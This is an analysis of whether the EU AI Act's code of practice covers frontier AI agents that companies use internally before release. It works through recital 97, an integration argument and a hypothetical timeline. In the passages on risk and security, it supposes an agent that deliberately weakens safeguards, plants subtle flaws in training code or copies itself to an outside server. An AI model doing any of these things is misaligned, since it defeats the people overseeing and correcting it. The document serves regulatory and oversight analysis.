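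## Does the code cover AI agents that a company uses in its own work?

The exclusions for research are of little help to a company once it uses a model for everyday work. If the company also sells the model in the EU, the code clearly covers the company's internal use, including use in building later models. It is less clear whether the code covers an unreleased AI agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out long tasks by itself. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, such an agent may already count as on the market, but this depends on how much weight a court gives the recital and on where the company's staff use the agent.

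### How companies use models before release

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which Pistillo cites, found that the best models inside AI companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The report covers February and March 2026. Individual leads can be longer, and a company that holds back a model keeps its lead until competitors catch up.

Pistillo also collects examples from system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the model's late training, and reported "increasingly broad uptake as time went on". OpenAI's staff used a pre-final version of GPT-5.5.

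Some of this work goes into building AI. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, made training those models more efficient, and Anthropic uses Claude models to help develop later ones. In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, with people still setting the research priorities.

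If an agent that writes training code makes a mistake that nobody notices, or deliberately weakens a safeguard, the flaw may end up in the next model and reach every customer. Pistillo also describes the wider worry that AI systems with a growing role in designing their successors could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the result.

### A released model that its maker also uses

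Suppose the invented company from the earlier sections releases its model in October 2027 and its engineers use it to write software. The chapter's glossary defines "use" to include a signatory's own use of its model. Under Measure 4.2, the company may therefore keep using the model internally only while it judges the risks acceptable.

Measure 7.1(2) is the most specific provision. In the Model Report, the company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". That covers an agent that writes training code, a model that grades a successor's answers, or one that watches other agents for misbehaviour. The measure does not require figures, so a company whose agents write most of its code could include only a sentence about "coding assistance" unless the AI Office asked for more.

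The company must also monitor the model in its own systems. Measure 3.5(3) applies if signatories "provide and/or deploy" AI systems that contain their own model. The Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, with no exception for the system's maker, so the engineers' coding agent should count. Suitable methods include logging the agent's inputs and outputs and reading its reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. But Samwald and colleagues list these only as examples and don't specify how often anyone must check the logs.

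What the company learns this way also informs its forecasts of when it will reach the next risk tier. Signatories must use their best efforts to gather information for these forecasts, and a company's own engineers may well notice a jump in a model's ability before its customers do.

A change in internal use can also reopen the assessment. Measure 7.6(3) lists a material change in a model's use as an example of a reason to update the Model Report, and that update requires a new full assessment. Suppose that at release engineers approve each change the agent suggests, and in January 2028 the company lets it run training experiments overnight with nobody watching. The argument that the model's risks are acceptable may have relied on those approvals, so the company would probably have to redo at least the loss-of-control part of its assessment, even though the model has not changed. It would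 have a "reasonable amount of time" to finish, and the overnight runs could start in the meantime if the company could still defend its judgement that the risks were acceptable.

### AI research as a source of systemic risk

In Appendix 1, Samwald and colleagues list possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's ability to automate AI research and development, evade human oversight, improve itself, or modify the environment in which it runs. Others depend on how a company sets up its agents, including how much computing power they can access and how much human oversight they have.

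These sources matter most for loss of control, a risk that every signatory must assess. The chapter defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Models that create or improve other models are among its possible causes, so a signatory cannot assess the risk properly by looking only at customers' use. If a company's agents help to train its models, the most obvious place for the risk to arise is its own laboratory.

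A company would have a weak case for objecting that internal events are not systemic because they do not spread to the EU market. Recital 110 of the Act mentions risks from models training other models, and a flaw in training code spreads through the resulting product.

### Recital 97 and purely internal processes

It is harder to say whether the code covers an unreleased agent, because the Act's duties for models depend on whether the model has been placed on the market. Recital 97 has two rules for companies that use their own models.

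The first is that a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. The other is the exemption for purely internal processes, which covers only work that is not essential to the company's products and services and does not affect people's rights.

The recital removes the exemption for the most advanced models, saying that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The word "always" suggests that coverage is unconditional, but a company could argue that no obligation is "relevant" until it has placed the model on the market. The European Commission took a middle position in its 2024 questions and answers. It said that a model with systemic risk cannot use the exemption, but that losing the exemption does not itself place the model on the market,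 which must happen before the obligations apply.

The Commission's guidelines give use that falls outside the exemption as an example of placing a model on the market. According to Freshfields, the example is a model that a company uses internally, where the work is essential to a product or service it offers to others or affects "the rights of natural persons in the Union". The Commission's FAQ gives almost the same example.

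The example does not mention systemic risk, so a company that uses its most advanced model only to summarise meetings falls outside the example, even though it cannot use the exemption either. This is probably not a contradiction, because the guidelines' list only gives examples, but it leaves the status of such a model unclear.

Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's memo, gives a narrower reading of the recital. It says the Act generally does not apply to a general-purpose model that a company uses only internally, provided the use is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights. That is a fair summary for ordinary models, but not for the models that the chapter concerns, because recital 97 treats them differently.

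Training code probably counts as "essential". The guidelines' example requires the process to be essential, but not the model used in it. A company cannot sell a model without training it, so training is essential even if the engineers could have written the code themselves. The company could reply that the example is about products that third parties already receive, such as a chatbot whose servers an agent keeps running, and that no third party receives a product still in training. That reply is reasonable, but it would fail as soon as the agent also worked on a product already on sale.

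### The argument that an internal agent is already on the market

Pistillo makes the fullest case for coverage, and his main argument uses the integration rule instead of the exemption. It runs as follows:

1. A company that wants useful work from a model has to connect it to tools, computers and internal information. The combination is an AI system under Article 3(1).
2. The company puts that system into service when it makes it available to its staff, because Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".
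3. Under recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.
4. The duties for model providers therefore apply, including Article 55 if the model has systemic risk.

A model that researchers study without building it into a system would fall outside the Act. Pistillo thinks this gap is small, since almost every practical use requires building the model into a system to some degree.

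Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that giving a model to one's own staff is itself placing it on the market. The Act does not define "in the course of a commercial activity", but an EU regulation on products linked to deforestation defines the same phrase to include use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". He has doubts about this argument because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

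Finally, he argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's weaker tools and leave out the most capable ones. He concedes that this may be less odd than it looks, because other commentators describe the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of the duties for systems.

### Objections to the integration argument

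The third step is the weakest because it depends on a recital. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it lists only placing on the market, although the lawmakers could have listed both.

Pistillo relies on a 1989 judgment, *Casa Fleischhandels*, in which the Court of Justice accepted that a recital may help interpret a rule. But his reading of the exclusion for scientific research depends on the principle that a recital cannot depart from its article. A critic could use that principle against him, since a company that gives a tool to its own engineers has arguably not offered it on any market.

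A reasonable reply is that the Act leaves "supply" and "commercial activity" undefined, so recital 97 can explain those words without contradicting them. The exemption for purely internal processes also supports Pistillo's view, because lawmakers would have had little need for it if internal use could never bring a model under the Act.

Article 2(8) excludes the development of AI models from the Act, and a company could also argue that this covers an agent writing training code for its next model. But the agent is a tool for developing that model, and the exclusion for the model doesn't extend to the agent. A competitor's commercial agent would still be within the Act's scope if the company's engineers used it for the same job. The exclusion also stops applying to the company's own agent when the company puts it into service.

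The hardest objection is practical. Anthropic's staff used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 while training continued. If every such use placed the model on the market, a company would have to complete a full assessment and a Model Report for an unfinished model, and might have to start again with the next snapshot. A court could avoid this by treating early use as testing, which Article 2(8) excludes, until staff begin to rely on the model for other work. But Pistillo accepts that it is unclear which activities before deployment the exclusion covers, and what Anthropic called "provisional internal use and evaluation" of the snapshots may or may not count as testing.

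The argument could also let a company use its own internal testing to postpone its duties, which the Commission would not welcome. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off for the extended 2027 deadline. If its staff in Europe had been using the model as an agent in July, OpenAI could say that it had placed GPT-5 on the market in time to qualify for the later deadline.

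The integration argument seems somewhat more likely than not to succeed for an agent with systemic risk that staff in the EU use for regular work. The wording of recital 97 fits this case closely, and an example in the guidelines shows that the Commission already accepts that internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The argument is clearly weaker if nobody uses the agent in the EU.

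### When staff and servers are outside the EU

Most of the large developers have their headquarters in the United States. Article 3(11) of the AI Act covers own use "in the Union", and Article 3(9) covers models made available "on the Union market". It is still unclear how broadly these phrases apply.

The clearest case is a company that gives its agent to staff in an EU office. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a product is put into service when an end user first uses it in the EU, so use by a single team in Dublin might be enough.

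If only staff in California use the agent and the servers are in Texas, there seems to be no use in the Union. Having the servers in the EU might be enough to change this. A company that runs its agent in a Finnish data centre for engineers in California could argue that its users are in California. That argument is less convincing if the agent works unattended and starts training jobs on the Finnish machines, because the work then takes place in the EU, with no user operating the agent from elsewhere.

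Two other parts of Article 2 reach further, but they concern AI systems. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the EU, and Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of research that an agent produces abroad and the company then shares with its European staff. The duties that matter here apply to models, so even if an agent were a system within the Act's scope, Article 55 would not apply until its model counted as placed on the Union market.

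The guidelines do not clearly settle the point either. According to Orrick, the Commission revised its examples so that each refers to the Union or European market. In the example on internal processes, as Freshfields gives it, "in the Union" follows the phrase about people's rights and may not apply to the product or service. If it does not, an agent in California that is essential to a chatbot sold in France could fit the example.

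A company that wants to avoid the question can block its European staff from using the agent until release. Weil advises American providers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts, and an internal access rule would have much the same effect. The rule would cause little disruption over two months, but it would not reduce the risk that the company loses control of the agent, which doesn't depend on where the engineers work. A signatory's Framework should cover the agent anyway, because Measure 1.1 refers to the models that signatories are using and sets no geographical limit.

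### An agent that writes training code for two months

In 2028 the invented company trains a second model in a new pre-training run, using well over 10^25 operations. On Monday 8 May it gives the model to its engineers, some of them in Dublin, as an agent that can edit code and start jobs on the training cluster. For nine weeks the agent writes much of the training code for the company's third model. On 10 July the company releases the second model in the EU.

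The company notified the Commission and updated its Framework before training, so those duties are the same under every reading. The other duties differ, and the table shows when Article 55 would start to apply to the agent under each reading. The company would comply by following the chapter's measures.

| Duty | Release reading | Training reading | Integration argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at trigger points | Due at release, based on earlier work | Once training compute passes 10^25 | From 8 May at the latest |
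| Full assessment | Complete by 10 July | Complete by 10 July | Complete by 8 May |
| Model Report | By 10 July | By 10 July | By 8 May |
| Monitoring in the company's own systems | From 10 July | From 10 July | From 8 May |
| Protection against theft and sabotage | From 10 July | Once training compute passes 10^25 | From 8 May at the latest |
| Reports on serious incidents | From 10 July | Once training compute passes 10^25 | From 8 May at the latest |

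Of the three arguments, only the integration argument makes the full assessment due earlier. Since most evaluations take 20 business days, testers would have to start in early April, before the engineers had the agent. If the AI Office accepted that the company was acting in good faith, the company could at best send an interim report on 8 May and the full Model Report by 29 May.

On the other two readings, the company could spend the nine weeks of internal use on its assessment, which is enough time for two rounds of 20 business days. But the agent would be writing training code throughout, and the AI Office might first read about it on 10 July, in the Model Report's description of how the company had used the model. By then the third model could be partly trained with the agent's code.

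The date is vaguer under the guidelines' example, because the company would place the model on the market when it first used the agent for an essential process. The agent might be fixing small errors on 8 May and designing the training run by June. It would be hard for the company to identify the day its duties began, or for the AI Office to prove it.

If the company cancelled the July release and kept the agent for its own staff, it would never have any duty under the release reading. The integration argument would still give the same result, because it depends on the engineers' use and not on customers. That argument therefore matters most in practice for agents that a company never intends to sell.

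According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office encourages informal cooperation while a model is in training. A company could use this cooperation to ask how the AI Office would treat its agent.

### What companies' own rules say about internal use

Several signatories test whether a model can automate AI research, though their published rules mostly concern what a model can do and less often what staff may do with it. Pistillo compares the versions of these rules that were current in 2025. OpenAI tracked whether a model could speed up AI research, including work to improve its own abilities. Anthropic had one threshold for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and another for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. Google DeepMind also had separate thresholds for accelerating and automating research, and a model met the automation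 threshold if it could replace any team working on AI capabilities at Google for about the same cost.

A threshold of this kind governs internal use only if the company attaches a safeguard to it. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards even during development at its Critical level. Google DeepMind went further in version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. It had been reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are low enough, before external launches, and it extended this practice to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its research thresholds.

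These rules may not be current, because Anthropic has rewritten its policy and OpenAI plans to rewrite its own. They also bind a company under the code only if they are in the Framework the company gives the AI Office. Still, they are useful evidence of what the leading developers consider feasible. A signatory that scheduled no check before wide internal use would have to explain why it did less than Google DeepMind had promised.

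### What the chapter leaves out

The chapter does not require a company to assess a model when internal use begins. The second draft had a separate step for this, but the chapter does not, and a company can choose trigger points that leave out the start of internal use.

The code also has no monitoring duty written for agents used inside the company. Measure 3.5 concerns monitoring after a model reaches the market, so it covers an internal agent built on a released model. If the model is unreleased, the measure applies only if the model counts as placed on the market under the integration argument or the guidelines' example.

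Other measures fill part of this gap. Samwald and colleagues mention monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as a possible safety mitigation, and a company would have to adopt it if its agents' risks were unacceptable without it. The security measures treat a model as a possible insider threat, and require the company to authorise every program with access to the weights and to monitor its networks. These measures could catch an agent that tried to copy itself to an outside server. They are less likely to catch one that stayed within its permissions and wrote training code with a subtle flaw, since that would look like ordinary work. People or other models would have to check the code to find the flaw, and a signatory has to arrange that only if it concludes that the check is an appropriate safeguard.

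California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo contrasts with the AI Act, is more explicit. It requires large developers to address how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their most advanced models. Signatories that fall under that law could include the same assessments and measures in their EU Frameworks with little extra work, and add a trigger point for when their engineers first get a new agent.
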